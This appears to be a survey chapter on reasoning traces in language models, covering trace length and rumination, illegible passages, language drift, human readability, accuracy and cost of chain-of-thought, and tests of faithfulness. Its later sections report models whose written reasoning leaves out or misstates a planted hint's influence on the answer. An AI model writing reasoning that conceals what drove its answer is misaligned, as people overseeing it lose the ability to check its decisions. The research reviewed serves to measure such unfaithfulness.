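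### How a trace reads beside a worked answer

Marjanović and colleagues reproduce R1's complete reply to a very easy question. A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber, so how many bolts does it take in total? The trace is about 400 words long. It restates the problem, includes the phrase "not super confident with these kinds of problems", and reaches the right answer, 3, about halfway through. It then rechecks three times whether "half that much" could mean something else, and each time concludes that it couldn't. The worked answer that follows is about 60 words long, with three numbered steps and no sign of doubt.

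The researchers read a number of R1's traces, drew up a list of stages, and had GPT-4o label 400 more traces from four kinds of task, checking its labels by hand. They found the same pattern throughout. R1 usually begins by defining the problem, then breaks it into parts and reaches a first answer. It then reconsiders that answer one or more times before settling on a final one. Defining the problem takes about as long for every kind of task, so most of the difference in trace length comes from the reconsidering.

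Some of these later rounds try a new approach, but many repeat one R1 has already checked, sometimes word for word. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination, and R1 does it more on harder problems. In one trace, R1 had to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table when three of them want to sit together. It found the correct answer, 720, on its first attempt. A second method gave 240, and R1 went back and forth between the two. By the twentieth round it had a third answer, 480.

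Expressions of confidence in R1's reasoning trace don't seem to show when it is nearly finished, because they are often followed by another check of the same point.

Traces are also long, even for simple questions. R1 averaged 1,388 tokens on the school math problems in GSM8K. On factual questions, its replies averaged about 200 tokens when the prompt included a passage containing the answer and about 1,300 when the passage was irrelevant, although in the second case R1 nearly always ended by declining to answer.

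This repetition may help some readers. Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school logic puzzles. They gave two small models longer and longer opening portions of each trace and measured how often the models could finish the problem correctly. A trace scored well if its early portions helped the small models reach the correct answer.

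The two models whose traces helped most, Kimi K2 Thinking and Nvidia's OpenReasoning, wrote some of the longest traces. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote fairly short traces with little repetition, and they ranked second to last in helpfulness. A strong model can skip a step that a weaker reader needs. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, but the correlation was weak (−0.39), and Kimi K2 Thinking tied for third in accuracy. The small models are only a stand-in for human readers, who may get lost or bored in a trace of 5,000 tokens.

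### Passages that make no sense

A reader who knows English and Chinese could follow R1-Zero's mixed-language traces, but some newer traces contain passages that nobody can follow. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined GPT-5, it found a reasoning passage with "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" among stray quotation marks, followed by "Now final code steps".

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reproduce this passage and review earlier reports of the problem. One of these, Jose (2025), found such passages in otherwise sensible traces from several reasoning models. Removing them made the models considerably less accurate. The passages might hold information in a form that only the model can use, or they might simply let the network do more computation, as rows of dots can.

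Researchers often use other language models to measure how common such passages are. *CLORE* (2026), for instance, averages three commercial models' estimates of the percentage of a trace that is illegible or irrelevant. This is quick, but it combines two different faults, since a clear remark can be irrelevant.

Sullivan and Koller try to explain why reasoning becomes less readable during reinforcement learning. They define language drift as the distance between what people would write and what the model writes:

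LD = average over x of Σ P(s, y | x) log [P(s, y | x) / p(s, y | x)].

Here P is the probability in human language of steps s and answer y given a question x, p is the model's probability, and the sum runs over all possible steps and answers. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards a fixed set of texts, which provably puts an upper limit on drift. Rewarding only the final answer sets no such limit, because the steps can change in any way that still leads to correct answers.

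Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers can't keep traces readable without losing performance. The proof doesn't establish this, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the steps. To earn the highest possible reward, a model must give almost no probability to wrong answers, which people do sometimes write. This alone makes the measured drift grow without limit, even if every trace is in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem can hold without any change in the steps. But they argue that on problems people can't solve, human-like steps would usually lead to a wrong answer, so a model that wrote such steps and still answered correctly would be using the words in a new sense.

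Their experiments give more direct evidence, though on a small scale. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on GSM8K, five times by imitation and five times by reinforcement learning. Other small models then tried to guess each final answer from part of the trace, without seeing the question. For the Llama and Gemma models, the answers were harder to guess after reinforcement learning than after imitation. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

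Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift occurs when a model has to learn something new. The Qwen base model could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer. This fits their explanation, but they compared only three models. They also found that Llama and Gemma models from different reinforcement learning runs had more trouble following one another's traces than models trained by imitation did. If this also happens in large models, a second model trained in the same way may not follow the first one's reasoning well.

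The drift in these small models was mild, and none of them wrote anything like the GPT-5 passage.

### What readers make of ordinary traces

Most traces consist of ordinary sentences, and several studies have tested how well readers understand them. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of reasoning for questions about which events happened at the same time: R1's own traces, short summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of R1's answers, and correct steps that an algorithm built by picking out the relevant facts. The fourth kind came from the same researchers' *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025).

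A separate group of 25 people read five examples of each kind and rated them from 1 to 5. The table gives some of the ratings. Higher is better in the first two columns and worse in the third.

| Kind of reasoning | "I could follow each step" | Consistent with the facts given | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's traces | 3.46 | 3.34 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.87 |
| Explanations | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
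| Correct steps from an algorithm | 4.84 | 4.84 | 2.31 |

The researchers also fine-tuned four small models on each kind. R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, although people found them the hardest to read. The algorithm's steps, which people liked best, were among the least useful for training. R1's traces were much longer than the alternatives, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of their style from that of their length.

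These ratings record how well people felt they understood the reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers could tell which earlier sentences in a trace a later sentence depends on. They split traces that R1 and Qwen3 had written for 15 school mathematics problems into sentences. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence, always choosing the most likely next token. If the new version meant something different, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one.

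Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 multiple-choice questions based on these results. Each question showed a trace up to a certain sentence and asked which of four marked earlier sentences that last sentence depended on. As a hint, it also showed how the last sentence would have begun if the correct earlier sentence had been missing.

Participants got 29% right on average, when guessing would give 25%. The best score was 48%. Scientific background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants agreed on an answer, but the popular answer was right only about 40% of the time. Participants did better on R1's traces (38%) than on Qwen3's (21%, below chance).

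One test question uses a problem in which James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the total distance. The last sentence shown from the model's reasoning is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct earlier sentence to link it to was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model would have started on something else. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but the model didn't need it because the figure was also in the problem.

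So the participants may have followed the arithmetic well, but they couldn't tell which sentences had affected what the model wrote next. The test also counts a sentence as unimportant if the model could find the same information elsewhere, which is common in such repetitive text. Still, someone who reads a trace to learn what led the model to a decision is trying to make this kind of judgement, and people could barely do it on these simple problems.

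Levy and colleagues looked at the effect on the next sentence, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, from September 2026, looks at a step's effect on the final answer. The researchers had the model finish the problem 50 times from each step of a solution and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed this proportion by more than 10 percentage points and they were at least 95% confident of the change.

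The wording of a sentence in the trace may reveal little about how much it affects the final answer. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer stayed the same. In another sentence, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94% because the model had found a wrong sign.

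The researchers then had language models of up to 32 billion weights judge from the text which steps were consequential. Most of the solutions came from small Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode off, so this was mainly a test of worked answers. Only about 2% of the steps were consequential. The judges did better than chance, but even the best score was about a ninth of the highest possible given the noise in the measurements.

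Training the judges on measured examples helped, mostly for solutions with wrong answers. Of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5%, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions, compared with 8% to 16% in correct ones. Wrong solutions may be easier to judge because the model often goes wrong when it states its answer, which is easy to look for.

The measure counts a step as consequential only if the solution could have gone another way there, so a step can be essential to the argument and still not count. If a model always divides 18 by 3 when it prices the pens, writing the division doesn't change its chance of reaching 24 dollars, because the model would have written it anyway. The judges were models, so the study doesn't show how well a mathematician would do. But even judges trained on thousands of measured steps found few of the consequential steps in correct solutions, so the text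 may contain little information about where they are.

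## How much does each form improve accuracy, and at what cost?

Researchers measure how much written steps help by subtracting a model's accuracy without them from its accuracy with them. The gain ranges from zero to more than 60 percentage points, depending on the task, the model and how the researchers got the model to answer without steps.

### Worked answers in 2024

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study of prompting for steps, and dates from just before reasoning models came into general use. It collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers at that year's conferences. Asking for steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as carrying out an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without.

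They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern. The largest gains were 66.9 points on the school math problems in GSM8K and 41.6 on the competition problems in MATH. Writing out steps made almost no difference on common-sense questions or reading comprehension, with exceptions such as StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts and where steps helped 10 of the 14 models.

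On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from dozens of subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought came from items with an equals sign in the question or in the model's reply. Because the sign could be in the model's own working, this group is partly a selection of questions that the model answered by calculating.

Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out why writing out steps helps with calculation. A model first wrote a plan, which for a mathematics problem was a short Python program. The model then either answered straight from the plan or worked through it line by line, or the researchers ran the program. Most of the gain came from working through the plan, and little came from having one. Running the program was usually more accurate still. These results fit the limit on how many dependent operations a network can do without writing out intermediate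 steps.

### Asking newer models for steps

Later chat models often write steps without being asked, so asking for them changes less. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested this in *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025) by asking each model every question 25 times. Asking for steps slightly raised the average accuracy of ordinary models, but it also caused some errors on questions they would otherwise have got right. It improved the accuracy of reasoning models little or not at all, and their replies took longer.

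*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy by 2.3 points each for Mathstral and Qwen2.5, which usually showed their working even without the prompt, and by 14.1 points for Llama-3.1, which sometimes gave its answer first. When asked how much water was in a mixture of fruit drinks, Llama began with "16 liters", calculated the correct figure of 15, and then argued for 16 again.

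Worked examples in the prompt helped GPT-3 a lot in 2022, but later they lowered accuracy in some cases. Mathstral scored 83.8% with only the question and at most 74.2% with examples from the dataset. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating the style of the examples interferes with how a model already solves problems.

Elaborate prompts don't do much better than simple ones. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. Eight models running without a reasoning trace averaged 48.3% accuracy when asked for just the answer. Five ways of asking for reasoning raised this by 3.9 to 4.7 points, with no significant difference among the five. For four models that were already writing a trace, none of the five changed accuracy by more than about half a point.

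### What counts as an answer without steps

These small gains may understate how much written steps help. If a model writes steps even when asked for only the answer, its score "without steps" already includes some of their benefit. Ariel and colleagues found that only four of the 20 published comparisons they examined had prevented this.

They measured the gain from requesting steps against two baselines. For the requested baseline, they asked the model for only its answer. For the forced baseline, they wrote the start of the answer themselves and stopped the model after 16 more tokens. On competition mathematics, with Qwen4-Max's trace switched off, requesting steps raised accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and 16.0 points over the forced one. The smaller figure is the gain a user will get from adding the request. The larger one is closer to the effect of the steps themselves,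 although starting a model's reply for it can also affect its answer.

The choice of baseline can change conclusions about which models benefit. Among 29 open models, switching baselines reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs. Researchers have often reported that larger models gain more from reasoning steps. On competition mathematics, this held in seven of eight model series with the requested baseline but in only four with the forced baseline.

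In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied six models whose traces can be switched off or turned down. On open-ended mathematics problems with the trace off, nearly every reply still contained explicit reasoning. When the researchers told the models to answer without reasoning, that share fell to 62% and mean accuracy fell by about 15 points. When they wrote the start of the final answer for four of the models, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 32.8%.

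Part of that 51-point drop may come from the unusual format, since the same treatment also lowered accuracy by 9 points on yes-or-no questions, where the models had seldom written steps anyway. Even so, worked answers seem to raise accuracy by several tens of points on the problems that showed the 51-point drop, including for a model with thinking turned off.

### The same model with its trace on and off

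Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one doesn't isolate the effect of the trace, because the two models usually differ in other ways. For example, figures in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) show that Qwen3-235B scored 85.7% on AIME 2024 with its trace on and 40.1% with it off, while Qwen2.5-72B, an older model without a trace, scored 18.9%. Switching the trace on therefore accounts for 45.6 points of the 66.8-point gap between the two models, and the other 21.2 points came from Qwen3-235B's size, data and other training.

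The table gives more results for the same Qwen3 model in its two modes.

| Test | Trace off | Trace on |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 24.7 | 81.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 37.7 | 80.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.3 | 70.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.9 | 71.1 |
| MATH-500 (easier competition mathematics) | 91.2 | 98.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions in many subjects) | 89.2 | 92.7 |
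| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| Arena-Hard (varied user requests) | 96.1 | 95.6 |

Like the gains from worked answers, the gains from traces are concentrated in mathematics, logic and programming. But these figures mostly show what a trace adds to a worked answer, since Qwen3 models nearly always show their working on mathematics problems when the trace is off. With the worked answer alone, the model scores 91.2% on MATH-500. The trace makes far more difference on the AIME, where a first approach often fails and the model has to try another.

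Even with the model held fixed, training can confound the comparison, because the developer trained the two modes on different replies. A weak result with the trace off may mean only that this mode got less training. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, the separate version without a reasoning channel, scored 70.3% on AIME 2025 according to its model card, compared with 24.7% for the hybrid with its trace off. This version has to write any steps in its answer, so a worked answer can come much closer to a trace in accuracy than it does in the table.

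Small models may gain less from a trace than large ones, or even lose accuracy. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with and without a trace on questions about three-dimensional scenes. The trace raised the 27-billion-weight model's score from 53.4 to 67.0 but lowered the 4-billion-weight model's score from 58.6 to 54.0. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025), models compared and ranked translations of sentences into formal logic. Qwen3-8B did about as well with a trace as without one, while a model with 30 billion weights improved by up to 6 points.

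A reasoning trace can add little to the score of a model that already does very well. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the trace raised Qwen3-32B's score on the main measure from 0.985 to 0.992 out of 1. The researchers ran their main experiments without the trace because they judged the improvement too small to justify the extra computation and delay.

### More effort from one model

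Preet and colleagues also compared effort settings, with a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at low effort and 8,192 at medium. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions for the two models that wrote no reasoning tokens when the researchers turned reasoning off. The models answered somewhat different sets of questions, so only comparisons within each row are exact.

| Model | Off | Low | Medium |
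|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2% | 73.4% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 68.1% | 70.2% |

GPT-5.4 got almost all of its gain at the low setting. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an average of 406 reasoning tokens per question at that setting but scored the same as it had without reasoning. Raising the token limit eightfold added at most 2.1 points for any of the four models in this comparison, probably because they rarely needed the extra tokens. At medium, they used only 7% to 20% of the tokens available.

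GPT-5.4 gained six times as much as Claude from turning reasoning on, possibly because Claude wrote some of its working in the answer when its trace was off. The researchers had asked for only the answer, but the check for reasoning tokens would not detect steps in the visible reply. Lei and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was unusually good at giving only the answer to multiple-choice questions, so its score with reasoning off may be closer than Claude's to a score without any chain of thought.

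The flat results at higher effort probably don't hold for harder problems, since the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 on the AIME kept rising as it reasoned for longer.

### Several short attempts instead of one long one

A trace uses tokens that could go to other things, such as more attempts at the same question. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested this trade-off in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason by distillation from R1. To skip the trace, they filled the reasoning channel with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then went straight to a worked solution.

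With no limit on length and a single attempt, the model was usually more accurate when it wrote the full trace. The exceptions were two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, where it was just as accurate without the trace and used less than a third of the tokens. When the model had many attempts and only one had to succeed, its accuracy without the trace matched its accuracy with the trace on every test.

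The researchers then gave both methods the same number of tokens, cutting the model off at the limit and making it answer. With 700 tokens per attempt, the model solved 51.3% of a set of school competition problems without the trace and 28.9% with it. At around 3,500 tokens, the model again did better with the trace on single attempts.

Several attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick out a good one. In theorem proving, a proof checker can do this perfectly. With a checker, parallel attempts without the trace matched the accuracy of one full trace with a seventh of the delay and a quarter of the tokens. For other problems, Ma and colleagues chose an answer by a vote across attempts, weighted by the model's confidence in each. On a set of olympiad problems, this scored 55.8%, compared with 54.1% for a single full trace, and had a ninth of the delay. The delay depends on the longest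 attempt, not the total length of all attempts, so this method can be faster without using fewer tokens.

Some of these differences are very small. In the comparison on AIME 2025 with equal limits, voting scored 33.3% without the trace and 30.0% with it, a difference of one question out of 30.

The study also helps separate the effect of the trace from the effect of training on traces. Even without its trace, the distilled model clearly beat an ordinary Qwen model of the same size and design on the AIME, programming and theorem proving, so training on traces had improved its worked solutions too.

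*AdaptThink* (2025) later supported part of the conclusion. It simplifies the method by leaving the reasoning channel empty, and finds that the trace brings a notable benefit only on hard problems. But cutting off a trace at 700 tokens is a poor test of short reasoning, because a model that would normally write a much longer trace may not have reached an answer by then. Aggarwal and Welleck's *L1* model, which had learned to aim for a given length, was much more accurate at short lengths than models whose traces were cut off. So the results at low token limits show that interrupted traces do worse than complete worked answers, but a trace written to be short might not.

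### When more reasoning doesn't help

Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning that continues after it stops being useful. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), Chen and colleagues reproduce a trace in which a reasoning model solved 2+3 thirteen times. Most of this repetition uses tokens without changing the answer. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes OptimalThinkingBench, a test that includes 72 domains, such as simple factual questions, where reasoning helps little or not at all and sometimes lowers accuracy.

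Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's accuracy rose with the length of its trace up to a point and then fell. The extra length may not have caused the errors, because a model also writes more when it is stuck on a problem.

Gema and colleagues varied how much models reasoned to test whether extra reasoning can itself cause errors (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025). They built tasks on which more reasoning lowered accuracy. One asks how many fruits someone has who has an apple and an orange, but adds an irrelevant remark about the probability that the apple is a certain variety. With longer traces, Claude models more often tried to use the probability in the answer. OpenAI's models were better at ignoring such remarks, but when a question resembled a famous puzzle, they tended to apply that puzzle's solution.

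In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. When they reasoned longer, they relied less on hours of study, the most sensible predictor, and more on weaker ones such as sleep. Giving them a few examples with the correct grades largely fixed this. The researchers chose tasks likely to mislead the models, so the results show that longer reasoning can make answers worse, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

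### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known argument about the limits of traces began with *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They tested models on puzzles that can be made gradually harder, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its trace on and off, and R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

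Shojaee and colleagues found that models solved the easiest puzzles as well or better without a trace. On harder ones the trace helped, but beyond a certain puzzle size accuracy fell to zero either way. Near that point the traces became shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a basic limit on how these models reason.

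Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short paper written with Claude Opus and partly meant as a joke. He pointed out that the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. He also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model could write, since a stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. Models could write a program that would produce the moves when asked for one.

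The objection about river crossing was right, but the one about length explains only part of the Hanoi result. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated the experiments and found that models still struggled at around eight disks, even though the solution takes only 255 moves and fits well within the length limit. When the river-crossing puzzles were solvable, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs of travellers.

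Accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of reasoning ability, because small errors build up, as in the cup shuffle. At 99% accuracy per move, a model completes all 255 moves in only about 8% of its attempts. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues asked a small model for one move at a time, starting afresh each time, and used voting to catch mistakes. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. This success came from the software around the model rather than a longer trace, but it shows that the model could handle the individual steps. The original collapse points also came from models of early 2025, so they don't show where the models of late 2026 would fail.

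### The price of one more correct answer

Developers pay for reasoning tokens on every question, including those the model would have answered correctly without them. So the cost of each additional correct answer is the extra cost per question divided by the gain in accuracy.

In the multiple-choice tests by Preet and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 590 reasoning tokens per question at the medium setting and scored 12.74 percentage points higher than without reasoning. That is about 4,600 tokens for each additional correct answer (590 / 0.1274). Claude Sonnet 4 wrote somewhere between 750 and 1,200 tokens per question and gained 2.1 points, or about 36,000 to 57,000 tokens for each additional correct answer.

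Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet 4 is 15 dollars per million output tokens, including tokens in the trace. At that price, each additional correct answer from Claude costs roughly 53 to 85 cents. If we apply the same price to GPT-5.4 to keep the comparison simple, each additional correct answer costs 7 cents. But moving GPT-5.4 from low to medium effort adds at least 342 tokens per question and raises accuracy by only 0.57 points, so each additional correct answer from that step costs at least 90 cents.

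If a model writes 50 tokens a second, the trace at medium effort delays each reply by about 12 seconds for GPT-5.4 and 15 to 24 seconds for Claude. Each additional correct answer takes about a minute and a half of writing for GPT-5.4 and 12 to 19 minutes for Claude.

Long traces on hard problems can be better value than these figures might suggest. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B gained 56.8 points from its trace, or one additional correct answer for every 1.8 questions. The Qwen team capped each reply at 38,912 tokens, so an additional correct answer took at most about 69,000 tokens. At 15 dollars per million tokens, that would cost just over a dollar, not much more than GPT-5.4's step from low to medium effort on much easier questions.

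## What does it mean for written reasoning to be faithful, and how is it tested?

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. It can raise accuracy even when it is unfaithful. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the prompt, the steps or the network and seeing what happens to the answer.

### Faithful, convincing and correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the model's process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether an offender will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

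They argue that human ratings can't measure faithfulness, because someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with a correct solution doesn't measure faithfulness either. If a model wrongly prices 18 pens by multiplying 18 by 4, writes that down and answers 72 dollars, its explanation is faithful even though its reasoning is wrong.

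An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they could use the type of highlight to judge whether the model was right, even though the highlights don't show how the model produced its output.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, sets a stricter standard, under which the steps must be logically sound, affect the answer and disclose all the relevant causes. By that standard the 72-dollar reply is unfaithful. The standard may suit someone deciding whether to trust an answer, but it makes it harder to discuss reasoning that accurately records a mistake. Most tests don't check for soundness, but mistakes in the steps can still be evidence of unfaithfulness.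 In one of the paper's examples, a model works out the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment, so the text leaves out whatever produced the 13.

Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is always simpler than the computation it describes, so anyone who looks for a case where the two differ will find one. It is more useful to know how faithful a model's reasoning is on different tasks.

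### Two paths to the answer

When a model writes steps before its answer, the prompt can influence the answer in two ways:

```
prompt ─────► written steps ─────► answer
   │                                 ▲
   └─────────────────────────────────┘
```

In every transformer, attention lets the answer's tokens draw on the prompt directly as well as on the reasoning steps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets three conditions for faithful steps based on these two paths.

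The steps are sufficient if they determine the answer without the prompt. Jia and colleagues measure this by the entropy H(y | s), the uncertainty about the answer y that remains given only the steps s. Four equally likely options give an entropy of 2 bits. If the steps make one option 97% likely and leave 1% for each of the others, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

The steps are complete if the prompt x then adds almost nothing:

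I(x; y | s) = H(y | s) − H(y | x, s) ≈ 0.

Suppose the written steps leave options B and C equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the prompt also contains a note that the answer is B, and the model always follows such notes, the note provides the missing bit, which affects the answer without appearing in the steps.

Finally, the steps are necessary if changing them changes the answer. Only an experiment can establish this.

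Steps can meet all three conditions and still mislead a reader. Once a model has written "so it must be B", the steps determine the answer and the prompt adds no further information about it, even if the note was the only reason the model argued for B. Jia and colleagues treat an unmentioned note as a sign of incomplete steps, but by their own formula that is true only when the steps don't already reveal the answer.

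The conditions can be applied without planting anything in the prompt by measuring how strongly the answer responds to tiny changes in the prompt's tokens and in the steps' tokens. In a test on two models, most of these measures ranked the models in the same order as judges who looked for acknowledged hints. One measure of necessity, which hides the steps while the model answers, gave the opposite order. With only two models, a measure has an even chance of matching the judges' order by luck.

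### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. The researchers ask a model a question and record its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different option. When the model switches to that option, they check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Anthropic, which published the work, compares the clue to a note slipped to a student before an exam. The researchers' clues included a user's opinion, an answer hidden in fake metadata, and a message saying the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer.

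If the written reasoning gives the clue as a reason for the answer, it includes one real influence, but the rest could still be inaccurate. If it doesn't, it leaves out a real influence, provided the clue caused the switch. That isn't certain in any single case, because models sometimes change their answers when simply asked again.

Chen and colleagues correct for this by assuming that chance switches fall evenly across the options. In an invented example of this kind of correction, a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, first without a clue and then with one. It switches to the hinted option on 300 questions, and on another 80 it switches to one of the two options that were neither hinted nor its first choice. The clue doesn't explain those 80 switches, so chance seems to produce about 40 per option. About 40 of the 300 switches to the hinted option were therefore probably due to chance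 too, leaving 260. If the model acknowledges the clue in 78 of the 300 cases, the correction raises the acknowledgment rate from 26% (78/300) to 30% (78/260).

The assumption fails when the clue is correct. A LessWrong replication, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a second try, without any clue, at questions it had got wrong. The model got about 15% of them right this time, so its chance switches often led to the correct option, which is the one a correct clue points to.

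Suppose 200 such questions come with a correct clue, and the model switches to the hinted option on 80. About 30 of those switches might have happened without the clue. If the model switched to the other two options 20 times, the even-spread correction would remove only 10 switches. If the model acknowledged the clue 20 times, the corrected rate would be 20/70, or 29%, but 20/50, or 40%, would be closer to the truth.

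*CRoS* (2026) avoids most of this because its hint test uses only wrong hints and open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly. A model is unlikely to switch by chance from a right answer to the particular wrong answer the hint suggests. But the resulting rate applies only to wrong hints, which models tend to acknowledge more often than correct ones.

### Deciding what counts as acknowledgement

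The result also depends on the classifier used to judge the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases in which 12 open reasoning models had switched to a hinted answer. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. The second passed whatever the patterns missed to a panel of three language models, which raised the rate to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer and produced a rate of 69.7%.

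The gap was much wider for some models. Qwen3.5-27B scored 98.9% with the patterns-and-panel classifier but 68.3% with the Sonnet classifier, a difference of 30.6 points, and fell from first place to seventh. For hints that gave someone's opinion, the two classifiers gave 97.3% and 53.9% respectively across all the models.

In Young's example of the disagreement, a model notes a professor's suggestion of B, analyses the chemistry, and writes that it "also" arrives at B. The patterns classify this as acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor, but Sonnet doesn't classify it that way because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible. But the model had answered differently without the hint, so the text probably misrepresents the hint's effect, even though it discloses the hint. The text would alert a reader to a suspicious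 clue in the prompt but mislead them about why the model chose B.

Young had no human labels to show which classifier was most accurate. Even with human labels, a high agreement rate can overstate a classifier's accuracy. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that their judge model agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. But only 36% of the cases it marked as acknowledging the hint actually did, and it found only 31% of the cases that did. Acknowledgement was rare in their data, so a judge could agree with most of their labels by marking every case as not acknowledging the hint.

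### When the model leaves the hint out

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a model's written steps can omit a hint and still contain reasoning that led to the answer. To test this, they collect the steps a model writes with and without the hint, then swap them between the two prompts. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities.

| Prompt | Steps | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
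| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.25 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.60 |

Adding the hint while keeping the old steps raises the probability by 0.15, which is the direct effect. Keeping the old prompt while changing the steps raises it by 0.50, which is the indirect effect. In this example, most of the hint's influence comes through the steps, even if the hint doesn't appear in them. Zaman and Srivastava often found indirect effects in real models too, so in those cases the steps helped determine the answer and didn't only justify one the model had already chosen.

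This gives readers only part of what they want from faithful reasoning, because the steps helped produce the answer but don't mention something that helped produce the steps. Zaman and Srivastava call such reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful, but the omission still matters to anyone checking whether the hint swayed the model.

They also measure faithful@k, an adaptation of pass@k that gives the probability that at least one of k attempts acknowledges the hint. It rose steeply with k for some kinds of hint, which they take as a sign of incomplete reporting. But a model that acknowledges a hint in 10% of its attempts has about an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts, even though someone who reads a single reply will see no acknowledgment 90% of the time.

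### Editing the steps

Other tests change the reasoning steps but not the prompt. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four, each meant to rule out one way the steps could be unfaithful. The worked answers used in these tests averaged four sentences.

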